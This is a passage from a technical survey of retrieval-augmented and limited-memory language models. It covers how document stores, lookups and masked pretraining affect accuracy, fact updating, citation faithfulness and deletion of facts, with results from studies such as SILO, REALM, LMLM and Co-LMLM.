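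Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, tested a store as a way to handle legal risk. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on text in the public domain or under permissive software licences. More than 85% of this text was computer code or legal material. They kept news, copyrighted books, private emails and other legally risky text in a store that the model used only when it ran, not in training. An author who objected could have a book deleted from the store without retraining the model.

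The table compares the perplexities of SILO and Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text with no such restrictions. Lower perplexity is better.

| Test text | SILO without a store | SILO with text in the prompt | SILO as a kNN-LM | Pythia without a store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
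| Books3 (mostly copyrighted books) | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight domains | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the kNN-LM store closed about 90% of the gap between SILO and Pythia, while adding text to the prompt closed 27%. The store's effect varied widely by domain. It closed the largest share of the gap on clinical notes, news and emails, and the smallest on books, which are a main subject of copyright disputes. Each domain also had its own store of similar text, an advantage that a general assistant would not have. Pythia also improved when given a store, and then outperformed SILO.

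SILO passes the removal test in a way that few other systems can. Min and colleagues point out that a deleted entry cannot contribute to any later prediction. The model never trained on the text in the store, so its weights should not contain a second copy. However, information from a deleted entry may remain in the model if it also appeared in the training data. For example, if a public-domain document quotes a deleted news story, the model may have learned the quotation from that document. Min and colleagues say that their design reduces legal risk without eliminating it.

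### Keeping the stored vectors up to date

A retriever works better if it learns which passages help the model. REALM, introduced by Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, learned this without any labelled examples. During training, the system hid a name or date in a sentence, retrieved several passages and tried to fill the gap. Gradient descent then changed the score of each passage in proportion to

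r(z) = [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1] · p(z | x),

where y is the hidden text. A passage gains if the model does better with it than it does on average. In the earlier example, the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with the current article and 0.68 overall, so r is (0.9/0.68 − 1) × 0.73, or about +0.23. For the old travel guide, it is about −0.23. Training therefore raises the article's score and lowers the guide's.

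Each training step also changes the network that encodes passages, so the vectors in the index, which came from an earlier version of that network, become stale. Guu and colleagues re-encoded all 13 million of REALM's passages about every 500 steps, or about 400 times over 200,000 steps. Sixteen processors worked on the index while 64 others trained the model.

Rebuilding REALM's index 30 times less often reduced its accuracy on Natural Questions from 38.2% to 28.7%. A comparable system without REALM's pretraining scored 31.3%, so joint training with a very stale index was worse than no joint training.

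Lewis and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the passage encoder and training only the question encoder and the generator. Borgeaud and colleagues froze their whole retriever. *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021) explains that if the passage encoder is also trained, the developer must repeatedly encode every passage and rebuild the search index, and both steps can be very slow. Freezing the encoder gives up some of the benefit of joint training but provides a stable interface, in Parnas's sense, so the language model can change while the index stays valid.

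The interface is expensive to change, though. If a better encoder comes out, its vectors are not comparable with the old ones, and the whole store needs encoding again. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, estimate the cost at two arithmetic operations per encoder parameter per token. For an encoder with 8 billion parameters and a store of 20 billion tokens, this comes to

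2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about half the compute they used to train a language model with 1 billion parameters. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about nine days. For a store as large as RETRO's, which held 1.75 trillion tokens during evaluation, the same processor would need more than two years, although the work is easy to divide among many machines. Encoding one rewritten passage of 900 tokens takes less than a twentieth of a second. Updating a document therefore takes very little compute, but updating the retriever can take as much as training a small model.

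### What happened to the obstacles of 2024

Asai and colleagues argued in a position paper that models with retrieval should replace models without it. They expected fewer factual errors, answers that are easier to check, simple removal of data, cheaper adaptation and smaller models. They also listed three obstacles to wider use: retrievers found useful text for factual questions but not for much else, retrievers and language models interacted too little, and the infrastructure for large stores was poor.

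The first obstacle has become smaller. Retrievers look for passages that resemble the question, and the usual store was Wikipedia. A passage that would help with a physics problem may use different words, or may not be in an encyclopaedia. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) used a much broader store of about 1.2 trillion tokens, which included web pages, scientific papers and mathematics. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, retrieval raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 1.5% to 74.0%. Accuracy also rose from 48.7% to 56.8% on the mathematics test MATH-500, and from 30.6% to 34.8% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.

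Retrieval can evidently help with reasoning, but much less than with facts. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from retrieving the test questions themselves, since Fang and colleagues found 32% of MATH-500 in common training datasets. In a separate experiment with their own models, they removed overlapping passages and retrieval still clearly helped.

Asai and colleagues wanted to address the second obstacle with new architectures and more joint training, but the main development has been that general models now call search as a tool. The model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. *RAG or Learning?* (2026), a study of how models cope with changing facts, includes a simple version in which the prompt lets the model request another search or give its final answer. Fang and colleagues think that the "Deep Research" products of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity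 probably give the model similar control. Developers also train search agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers.

The model and the search engine therefore interact more closely than in 2020, but through queries and text instead of shared layers. This helps modularity because an engineer can replace the search engine without changing the model's architecture. However, the system is harder to follow because the model now chooses the queries as well as reading the results, and one poor early query can affect everything it reads afterwards.

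Infrastructure has improved for stores of moderate size. With compression, the index for Singh and colleagues' 20 billion tokens takes up about 4 gigabytes, and the text itself up to 80. Reading the retrieved passages takes more computation than searching for them. For a model with 3 billion parameters, reading five passages adds about 14 times as much computation as encoding the question. Stores with more than a trillion tokens are still demanding, and Fang and colleagues had to search theirs in separate pieces and merge the results.

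Retrieval has thus become common, but it has not replaced undivided models, as Asai and colleagues proposed it should. The usual system is a large undivided model that has memorised a great deal and can also retrieve documents.

### How much a store can replace

If a store can do the work of parameters, developers could train smaller models and leave more text outside. Singh and colleagues measured this trade-off by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and giving them stores of up to 20 billion. They fitted the formula

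L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹).

L is the loss on the correct answer, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and R is the size of the store in tokens. P is the loss without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is the reduction due to the store. The constants C, δ, ζ and η are estimated from the data and differ between benchmarks. When δ is positive, larger models gain less from the store. On Natural Questions, δ is about 0.6, so if the size of the store and the ratio of training tokens to parameters stay the same, a model with 3 billion parameters gets about half the reduction of one with 1 billion.

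A store with only one token per parameter typically delivered 91% of the largest improvement measured. Which models benefited most depended on the measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models with little training, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger models with more training. Developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether retrieval matters more or less as models grow, depending on whether they looked only at loss or only at accuracy.

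Fang and colleagues trained models on a collection of text, let them search the same collection, and calculated how many times as much training computation a model without retrieval would need to match them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The average was about 4.9. The ratio peaked at 7.2 for their second-smallest model and fell to 2.9 for the largest. Borgeaud and colleagues had found a constant gain up to 7 billion parameters, but they measured how well RETRO predicted text, not how well it answered exam questions. All these experiments used models much smaller than today's largest, so it is uncertain how far the decline continues.

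Both recent studies found that retrieval helps even when the model has already trained on the text. In Singh and colleagues' larger models, a store of old training text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of a store of new text. Training evidently leaves much of the information in a text hard to recall, so keeping the training data searchable can improve capability. However, deleting a document from a store of training text does not remove whatever the model's weights retained from it, which limits modularity.

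### When the weights already hold an answer

Replacing a document updates a system's answers only if the model uses the new version. After training REALM, Guu and colleagues tested it with Wikipedia copies from 2018 and 2020. One test sentence was "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver". The company's page dates from 2019, and the model could not fill the gap with the 2018 copy but predicted "Lawrence" with the 2020 copy. For the prime minister of the United Kingdom, however, it predicted "Thatcher" with both copies, although Margaret Thatcher left office in 1990. Guu and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised her name because Wikipedia mentions it so often.

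These are single examples, but they suggest that the facts a model has seen most often may be the hardest to update through a store. In another sign of overlap, Lewis and colleagues found that RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the questions from Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This is useful when the memorised answer is correct, but after a fact has changed, the model can give the old answer whenever the retriever misses the new page.

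More recent models can also fail to use what they retrieve. Fang and colleagues found that adding retrieval to a model changed 28% of its answers on MMLU, while roughly doubling its size changed 40%. They took this as a sign that when retrieval doesn't help, the model ignores the passages more often than it is misled by them. This evidence is indirect, because an answer can also stay the same when the passage agrees with it.

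A system can retrieve the right correction and still fail on questions that require several steps. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports a test with Llama 3.1 8B in which the retriever ranked the correct update first, however many updates had accumulated. But on questions that combine two facts, accuracy was at least 64 percentage points lower than when the model read the whole corrected text. The paper notes that the model's limited reasoning ability may explain part of the gap. Still, the result resembles what happens after an edit to the weights, when the model has the new fact but often fails to work out its consequences.

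A common remedy is to instruct the model to rely on the retrieved text. The standard retrieval prompt in *RAG or Learning?*, for example, tells the model to answer using only the retrieved statements. Nothing enforces this instruction, and the model can still produce the old fact because it remains in the weights. In a kNN-LM, an engineer can raise λ, the share of the prediction that comes from retrieved neighbours, and calculate exactly how much influence the weights retain. However, raising λ risks giving too much influence to poor neighbours. A more thorough solution is to train a model not to memorise such facts.

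Ordinary training stored much of RETRO's knowledge in its weights, even though a document store was available. With retrieval switched off, RETRO performed only slightly worse than a transformer trained without a store. The system can therefore tolerate a database failure, but emptying the database would remove far less knowledge than one might expect.

### Whether the cited passage produced the answer

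A retrieval system can show its sources, which is probably its most visible advantage for users. However, a cited passage may support a statement without having influenced what the model wrote, in which case the citation is correct but not faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how this can happen when a model answers from its weights and then attaches a plausible source.

This behaviour is called post-rationalisation, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested a Cohere model for it. The researchers took a statement from the model's answer and added it to documents that had not been its source. These were random documents, documents the model had marked as relevant but never cited, and documents it had cited for a different point. If the model then cited one of them for the statement, the researchers counted this as a sign that it was matching documents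 to its answer after the fact. They concluded that the behaviour is probably common.

The test depends on that interpretation. A document with the added statement does support that statement, and the model may really have read it there. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that they considered necessary and still found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

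Khan and Bhuyan also compared an ordinary instruction-following model with three search agents that developers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The agents cited sources no more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse. This would be expected if the training rewards only the final answer, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it came from the page or from memory. The study used only free computing resources, so the rate may well differ in the largest commercial systems.

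A correct citation may be enough for a reader who only wants to check a claim, because they can verify the answer regardless of how the model produced it. Predicting what will happen to the answer if an editor changes the page requires a faithful citation, meaning one to a page the model actually relied on.

Some designs make this easier to measure. Guu and colleagues defined the retrieval utility of a passage as

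log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x, ∅),

where ∅ is an empty document. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.2 without it, the utility is log 4.5, or about 1.5. A value near zero means that the model would have given the answer anyway. This is close to a direct inspection test, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a second run without the passage.

RAG-Token can estimate which document mattered for each word. When it wrote a clue about Ernest Hemingway, one document had most of the weight at the start of the title *A Farewell to Arms* and another at the start of *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title, the weight was spread more evenly across the documents. BART could complete both titles without any documents, so Lewis and colleagues concluded that retrieval had guided the model to the right title and the model's parameters had supplied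 the rest. A single citation for the whole sentence would not show which words depended on retrieval.

The calculation is simplest in a kNN-LM. In the example with λ at 0.65, "Astana" has a probability of 0.56, and the store supplies 0.49 of that 0.56, or 88%. An engineer can trace this share to individual entries and the documents they came from. Explaining why those entries were the nearest is harder, because the distances depend on the model's internal vectors.

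### Who can change the store

Lewis and colleagues described their store as "human-readable" and "human-writable". Anyone who can edit it can change the system's answers without any access to the model. An editor can correct the capital of Kazakhstan or, just as easily, insert a false one on purpose. The risk is greatest when the store includes pages that outsiders can edit, or when the system searches the open web. Errors can also be accidental, and Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia, like any other source, will probably never be entirely accurate or free of bias.

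False text in the document store is easier to find and repair than damage to the model's weights. If the operator keeps old versions and a record of who changed each passage, someone can find the false text and restore the original in minutes. But the system may already have given wrong answers, each citing a page that supported it at the time.

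## Language models pretrained to look facts up

SILO avoided memorising the text in its store by leaving whole documents out of training, but it also missed everything else those documents could teach, such as how people write news reports. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on ordinary encyclopaedia text but excluded the facts from the training loss, and the model learned to fetch them from a database. They published the method in 2026 as *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. A limited memory language model, or LMLM, is meant to have little parametric knowledge that could compete with the database.

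### One sentence about Napoleon

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Before training, a separate model inserts a lookup call just before the date. The call contains an entity (Napoleon), a relation (Birth Date) and the value the database would return. Special markers separate these pieces from the ordinary text.

| Piece of text, in order | What supplies it when the model runs | Does it count in the training loss? |
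|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | The model | Yes |
| A marker that opens the lookup | The model | Yes |
| "Napoleon", a separator, "Birth Date" | The model | Yes |
| A marker that requests the value | The model | Yes |
| "August 15, 1769" | The database | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | The lookup software | No |
| "August 15, 1769" | The model | Yes |

The loss is the usual one with a mask m added:

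L = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. This technique is called loss masking.

The date appears twice, and its second appearance still counts towards the training loss. If the model had to recall the date, it might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The loss would be 6.9, and gradient descent would push the weights towards storing the date. But because the date also appears a few tokens earlier, the model can learn to copy it and give it a probability of 0.99. The loss is then only 0.01, so gradient descent does very little to make the model memorise anything about Napoleon.

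After writing "Napoleon was born on", for example, the finished model opens a lookup and writes the entity and the relation. The software then pauses the model, compares an embedding of the query with the embeddings of the stored triplets, and inserts the value from the closest one. If no triplet has a similarity of at least 0.6, it inserts "unknown" instead. The model then continues writing. Because the matching is approximate, a query for "Date of Birth" can still find an entry filed under "Birth Date".

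Changing the stored value for Kazakhstan's capital from "Nur-Sultan" to "Astana" changes the text that the model copies. A RAG system also gives its model the new name, but that model has usually been trained on the old one.

### Building the database

Zhao and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, far too much for people to annotate. They had GPT-4o insert lookup calls in a small sample of documents. GPT-4o had access to each whole passage, so some of its queries depended on later sentences and were unusable for a model that writes from left to right. To filter out the bad calls, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3.1 8B on the sample and discarded the tenth of the calls that it predicted least accurately. They then trained another copy of Llama on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate the whole corpus.

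The annotations also became the database, which has 54.6 million triplets, with 9.5 million distinct entities, 8.5 million relations and 16.2 million values. The number of relations is surprisingly high. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) used 99 relations from YAGO, a curated encyclopaedic database with millions of triplets. The annotator evidently invented new names for relations very often, so the same fact can be stored under several names, and someone who wants to delete it may have to find them all.

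Annotating the text also took roughly as much computation as training Zhao and colleagues' largest model, which has 382 million parameters. An annotating model with 8 billion parameters needs about 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁹), or 4.8 × 10¹⁹, operations just to read 3 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so eight passes over the same text with the 382-million-parameter model take about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Annotation would add proportionally much less computation for a large model, and several models can share one annotated corpus.

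### Fourteen bits for each fact

One argument for the database is that a small model has little room for facts. Crespin and colleagues put the capacity of language models at about two bits per parameter, a figure they take from work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. For a model with 382 million parameters and a database of 54.6 million triplets, this gives

(2 × 382 million) / 54.6 million ≈ 14 bits per triplet.

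Fourteen bits can distinguish 16,384 (2¹⁴) possibilities. Identifying one day in two centuries takes about 16 bits, and one of the database's 16.2 million values takes 24. Most facts take fewer bits than that, because some values are much more common than others and the context often narrows the choice. But the model also uses its parameters for grammar and everything else it does.

Ordinary training may also fall short of the ceiling of two bits per parameter. Zhao and colleagues, who draw on the same work, note that a model may learn a fact poorly if the fact appears fewer than a few hundred times in training. They trained their own models on eight passes through Wikipedia, so a fact that appears in only one article would get eight exposures.

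The argument from capacity weakens as models grow. By the same arithmetic, Llama 2 7B has room for about 256 bits per triplet, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would have room for more than 58,000. The main reasons for large models to use a database are instead that they see rare facts too seldom to learn them and that developers want to correct or delete individual facts.

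Crespin and colleagues cite work by Houliston and colleagues (2025) suggesting that external lookup outperforms memorisation when capacity is limited in this way. Their own explanation is that the burden of memorising grows with the number of facts, while the burden of learning to query grows only with the number of relations. Once a model has learned to query birth dates, it can look up anyone's. On this account, the 8.5 million relations in Zhao and colleagues' database are a weakness, because they make querying harder to learn.

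### Accuracy against models of the same size

Zhao and colleagues trained each LMLM alongside a standard model that had the same architecture and training text but no lookups. They used three tests of factual accuracy. FactScore breaks a generated biography into single statements and measures the percentage that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a sentence such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …", and in PopQA it answers questions about little-known subjects.

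| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 382M parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382M | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| LMLM, 355M | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 355M, with RAG | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |

The largest LMLM more than doubled the FactScore of its standard counterpart and came close to Llama 2 7B, which has 18 times as many parameters. About two thirds of the LMLM's statements were still unsupported. The standard model described the footballer Ko Itakura as an album by a Japanese singer. The LMLM looked up his position and date of birth and got both right. It then queried the year he joined his club, received the club's name, and wrote "2013" anyway. A reader can see from the lookup log that the year did not come from the database, whereas the origin of a stated fact is much harder to trace in an undivided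 model.

Ordinary retrieval did better than the LMLM on T-REx, by 17 points. Zhao and colleagues point out that the test sentences come word for word from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia nearly always finds the right passage. The LMLM did better than GPT-2 with retrieval on the other two tests. A small model may struggle to pick the relevant fact out of four retrieved passages, whereas a lookup returns only the value. The LMLM would probably compare less favourably if both systems used a larger model that reads well.

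Leaving out facts did not seem to hurt general language ability. On five tests of language understanding, the 382M LMLM averaged 37.8% and the standard model 37.7%. But random guessing would score 30.7%, so a loss would have been hard to detect. The LMLMs also predicted held-out Wikipedia text better, with perplexity about 2 points lower on average when they wrote their own queries. That test forced lookups in the right places, which a model running freely has to choose for itself.

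Approximate matching was important. When Zhao and colleagues restricted the 382M model to queries that already existed in the database, its FactScore fell from 31.9 to 23.5. Stricter queries would be easier to audit, but with this database they made the model considerably less accurate.

### Forgetting ten invented authors

Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a standard benchmark for unlearning, to test whether deleting a database entry makes the system forget. TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's training data.

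In the version they used, a model first trains on all 4,000 questions and answers and then has to forget the 5% that cover ten of the authors. The benchmark compares it with a reference model trained only on the other 3,800. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for whether the two models behave differently on questions about those ten authors. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. Matching the reference model is a better target than giving wrong answers, since a badly damaged model would also give wrong answers. A separate score, model utility, measures how well the model can still answer questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

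Zhao and colleagues turned the 4,000 answers into database entries, trained Llama 3.2 1B to query them, and deleted the entries for the ten authors. Forget quality rose above 0.05 and utility didn't fall. The strongest competitor, negative preference optimisation, trains a model to avoid the unwanted answers. It lowered utility and worsened answers about authors the model should have remembered.

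The result is encouraging, but TOFU is an easy case for a database. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database covered all the invented facts, and each fact concerned a single fictional person with no connection to the rest of Wikipedia. The p-value shows only that the test found no difference, not that none exists. The test also produces a single result for the whole set, so we can't use it to identify an individual fact that survived or to learn how it survived.

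### What survives a deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined deletion one fact at a time, using the released 382M model. They put the same question to the model in three states:

- with the database intact
- with the fact deleted and lookups still on
- with the fact deleted and lookups off

Raeesi and Roed deleted each fact under every alias they had listed for it. They used 2,038 target facts and six phrasings of each question, for 12,228 deletions in total. A right answer with lookups off must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the model is right only when lookups are on, another entry must have led it to the answer.

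One set of 100 facts came from the released database of 54.6 million triplets. The other sets came from twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports, which Raeesi and Roed built to make deletion harder in different ways. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Database | What it contains | Right answers before deletion | Deleted answers the system still gave |
|---|---|---|---|
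| Released | Triplets from Wikipedia | 46 | 0.7 |
| Base | One entry per fact | 33 | 3.7 |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | 33 | 6.2 |
| Collision | Also similar entries with different answers | 46 | 7.2 |
| Noise | Also differently worded entries with the same answer | 33 | 13.6 |

The weights produced the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases. Almost all the deleted answers that survived came from neighbouring entries. For example, after Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the closest remaining entry was "Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C.", and the system gave the same answer as before. In a Collision database, the closest entry was for the largest city, so the deletion worked, but the system confidently gave the wrong answer, "New York City".

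The average for the Noise databases combines very different results. On countries, the system answered about 58% of questions correctly before deletion and still gave about 35% of the deleted answers afterward, so it kept more than half of what it could answer. On politicians, it gave almost none of the deleted answers, but this shows little about the effect of deletion because the system had scored close to zero on that database even when it was intact.

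This problem also affects the best result. All 100 facts were in the released database when testing began, yet the system answered only about 46% of the 600 questions correctly. After the deletions, it still gave 4 of the deleted answers. That is a survival rate of about 0.7%, or 1.4% if we count only the roughly 276 questions it had got right before. Both rates are low, but 46% accuracy with the right entry in the database would be a serious shortcoming in a real product. Accuracy was about 80% when the model had to continue a sentence, which resembles its training, and under 50% for direct questions.

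The 0.11% figure probably understates how much the weights retain. With lookups off, the software returned "unknown", and a model that has learned to copy returned values will tend to base its answer on that. The audit also counted only exact matches. In one set of prompts about countries, there were none, but on average 18% of the words in the deleted answer appeared somewhere in the output. Some of those will be common words or guesses. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they disconnected the database. FactScore fell to 12.8, just below the standard model's score, but the LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences correctly, compared with 52.0% for the standard model. Many of these sentences contain clues to the answer, so this result doesn't prove that the model had memorised the facts, but it does suggest that someone trying to extract information from the weights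 could get more than the audit did.

Another setting may have made deletion look worse than it would be in normal use. Zhao and colleagues' software returns "unknown" when nothing in the database is similar enough, but Raeesi and Roed had it return the closest entry regardless. This may explain why some answers remained correct after deletion even with the Base databases, which offered no other way to reach the fact. For instance, if two countries share an official language, the entry for one can happen to supply the right answer for the other.

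Raeesi and Roed conclude that whether a fact is gone depends more on the database administrator than on the model. They suggest storing each fact in a single record to which all its aliases point, or deleting every entry within a certain distance of the target. Deleting by distance could easily remove facts that should stay, such as the largest city along with the capital. A single record is cleaner, but it requires an orderly database, which automatic annotation did not produce.

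### Adding lookups to an existing model

Most developers can't pretrain a model from scratch, and many organisations already have a curated database. *KARLA* describes a system for these developers and organisations. Crespin and colleagues fine-tuned existing Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on synthetic paragraphs full of lookup calls, again masking the returned values. Each relation has its own token, so the model can't look up a relation that the database lacks. They report that the models gave the updated value from the database even when it contradicted the information stored in their weights.

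Deleting an entry from the database may not remove the fact from the system, because the original pretraining already stored many facts in the weights. During training, the software reported a failure for one lookup in ten, which taught the model to fall back on its own memory. This makes the system more useful when the database has gaps, but it can also bring back a fact that someone deleted on purpose. KARLA may therefore pass the update test but fail the removal test, because masking began only after the original pretraining. The log still records the failed lookup, so a reader can tell that the answer came from memory.

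### Queries without words

Triplets are better suited to facts like birth dates and capitals than to most of what people write. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with short passages copied from the text, and replaced the written query with a vector, which is why "Co" stands for "continuous-query".

The annotator now marks "August 15, 1769" as a fact and writes a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" During training, the model reads the sentence and produces an internal vector f at the marker that opens the fact. It also reads the question and produces a vector q at the end of it. A contrastive loss then rewards the model when f is closer to its own question than to the other questions in the same training batch:

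ℓ = −log [exp(f·q/τ) / Σ exp(f·qₖ/τ)], summing over all questions k in the batch.

All the vectors have length one, and the temperature, τ, is 0.07. Suppose the batch has three questions. The dot product of f is 0.8 with "When was Napoleon born?", 0.6 with "Where was Napoleon born?" and 0.1 with a question about the Eiffel Tower. Dividing by 0.07 magnifies these differences, so the fraction for the right question is about 0.95 and the loss is 0.06. With a temperature of 1, the fraction would be 0.43. Training also applies the formula from each question to the facts, averages the losses for the two directions, and adds 0.25 times that average to the ordinary masked loss.

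After training, the model reads the corpus once more. The system stores the vector at every fact marker as a key, with the marked words as its value and a link to the source document. When the model later produces a fact marker, the system finds the nearest key and inserts its value. It no longer uses the questions. This resembles a kNN-LM, but the system searches only at fact markers, and it gives the model text to read instead of adjusting the next-token probabilities.

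Wikipedia alone produced a store of about 240 million items, while a version of the older LMLM that Feldman and colleagues rebuilt for comparison had about 145 million triplets. Adding 90 billion tokens of educational web pages brought the store to about 2.2 billion items. The larger store clearly improved predictions of web text and made predictions of encyclopaedia text only slightly worse, so the search still worked with the extra 2 billion items.

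The next table gives accuracy for models with about 360 million parameters. Every model except the rebuilt LMLM was trained on web pages as well as Wikipedia. Co-LMLM used the Wikipedia store for these scores. SimpleQA Verified is a checked version of SimpleQA, and TriviaQA is a broad set of quiz questions.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA | TriviaQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.3 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 50.5 |
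| Standard with RAG | 15.3 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 86.4 |
| Rebuilt LMLM | 5.6 | 26.6 | 15.6 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 21.7 | 50.6 | 36.9 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 27.8 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 86.5 |
| Co-LMLM without its store | 0.5 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 33.3 |

Co-LMLM scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, which Feldman and colleagues note is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. That is high for such a small model, but the benchmark is meant to measure what models can recall from their weights, and Co-LMLM looks the answers up. The fairer comparison is with the standard model using RAG, which scored 15.3 on the same benchmark but did better than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and much better on T-REx. Combining Co-LMLM with RAG gave the best or nearly the best result on every test, so each method seems to supply something the other doesn't.

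Co-LMLM is also good at using what it retrieves. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA questions, of which the model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these, the search returned the wrong item, and in 12 the model never looked up the right thing. The model retrieved the correct answer but failed to use it in only one case. Models in ordinary retrieval systems often seem to ignore the passages they receive, so training a model to depend on its store may be an advantage when the store changes.

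Choosing when to look something up is harder. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised the SimpleQA Verified score from 21.7 to 27.6. On PopQA, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

### What an unreadable query costs

With the original LMLM, an auditor can read both the model's query, such as one for Napoleon's birth date, and the result, "August 15, 1769". With Co-LMLM, the auditor can read the returned text and trace it to a document, but the query is a list of numbers. This matters mainly when the answer is wrong, because the auditor can't easily tell whether the query was wrong or the search returned the wrong item.

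When Feldman and colleagues asked who directed *The Photo*, for example, the system retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then details of a photographic magazine. They suggest that the search gave too much weight to the word "photo". This is plausible, but a query written in words would have shown whether the model was searching for a film at all. Because training pulls each query vector towards a question, an engineer could perhaps find the nearest question in a long list of possible ones, though this would give only an approximate translation.

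To measure the benefit of vectors, Feldman and colleagues trained a variant of Co-LMLM that writes each query as a question in plain English. The variant scored 7.5 on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 21.7 for the vector version, and 43.2 on PopQA, compared with 50.6. It took about 29 milliseconds to form each query, instead of 2. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the variant's use of a general-purpose embedding model for search, whereas Co-LMLM's vectors were trained for the task. The experiment therefore shows that vectors worked better in this system, but not that readable queries must always be so much slower and less accurate.

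The change also makes the store harder to manage. An administrator can search for triplets about Napoleon by name, but a stored value that reads "August 15, 1769" doesn't mention him, so the administrator has to go through the source documents. The same date may also appear many times, because the store has an item for every marked passage. Co-LMLM passed the TOFU test after Feldman and colleagues deleted the relevant items, but the test has the same weaknesses here as before. Given what Raeesi and Roed found with triplets, leftover copies and paraphrases are likely to be at least as much of a problem here.

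Co-LMLM's language model and store are also less independent than those of a system that stores triplets. Triplets are plain text, and a general embedding model matches them to queries, so a new language model that learns the query format can use the same database. Co-LMLM's keys are the language model's own internal vectors, so replacing the model means rebuilding the store, as with a kNN-LM. Feldman and colleagues say that adapting the store after further training is an open problem.

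### Which facts stay in the weights

All these experiments are small by current standards. The largest LMLM had 382 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia alone. Co-LMLM trained on far more text but was no larger. Larger models memorise facts after fewer exposures, and they may learn facts from passing mentions even when those facts are masked elsewhere. So it is uncertain whether masking would keep their weights as free of facts.

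When the annotator misses a fact, the model trains on that fact as ordinary text. Feldman and colleagues estimate that their annotator missed 19 of 723 facts, or under 3%, in a sample of Wikipedia articles. At that rate, a corpus with billions of facts would still have tens of millions in the training loss. About a quarter of the annotations also had some error, such as a question that gave away information from later in the document.

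The methods also cover only some kinds of knowledge. A triplet can hold a date or a place of birth, and a short passage can hold somewhat more, but neither is a natural way to store how to prove a theorem or why a war began. Zhao and colleagues found that moving more triplet facts to the database kept improving accuracy, but they describe broader and more abstract knowledge as an open problem. Connections between facts are also difficult, because an editor who gives Prince a new brother still has to find and change every other affected entry. Raeesi and Roed's audit did not include questions that combine several facts.

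Co-LMLM leaves some facts in the weights on purpose. Its annotator's instructions exclude anything that an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as "Paris is the capital of France". This avoids pointless lookups, but well-known facts can also change. Leaving them unmarked could keep outdated answers in the weights, like REALM's "Thatcher", where editing the database can't correct them.

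## Memory modules whose contents are learned vectors

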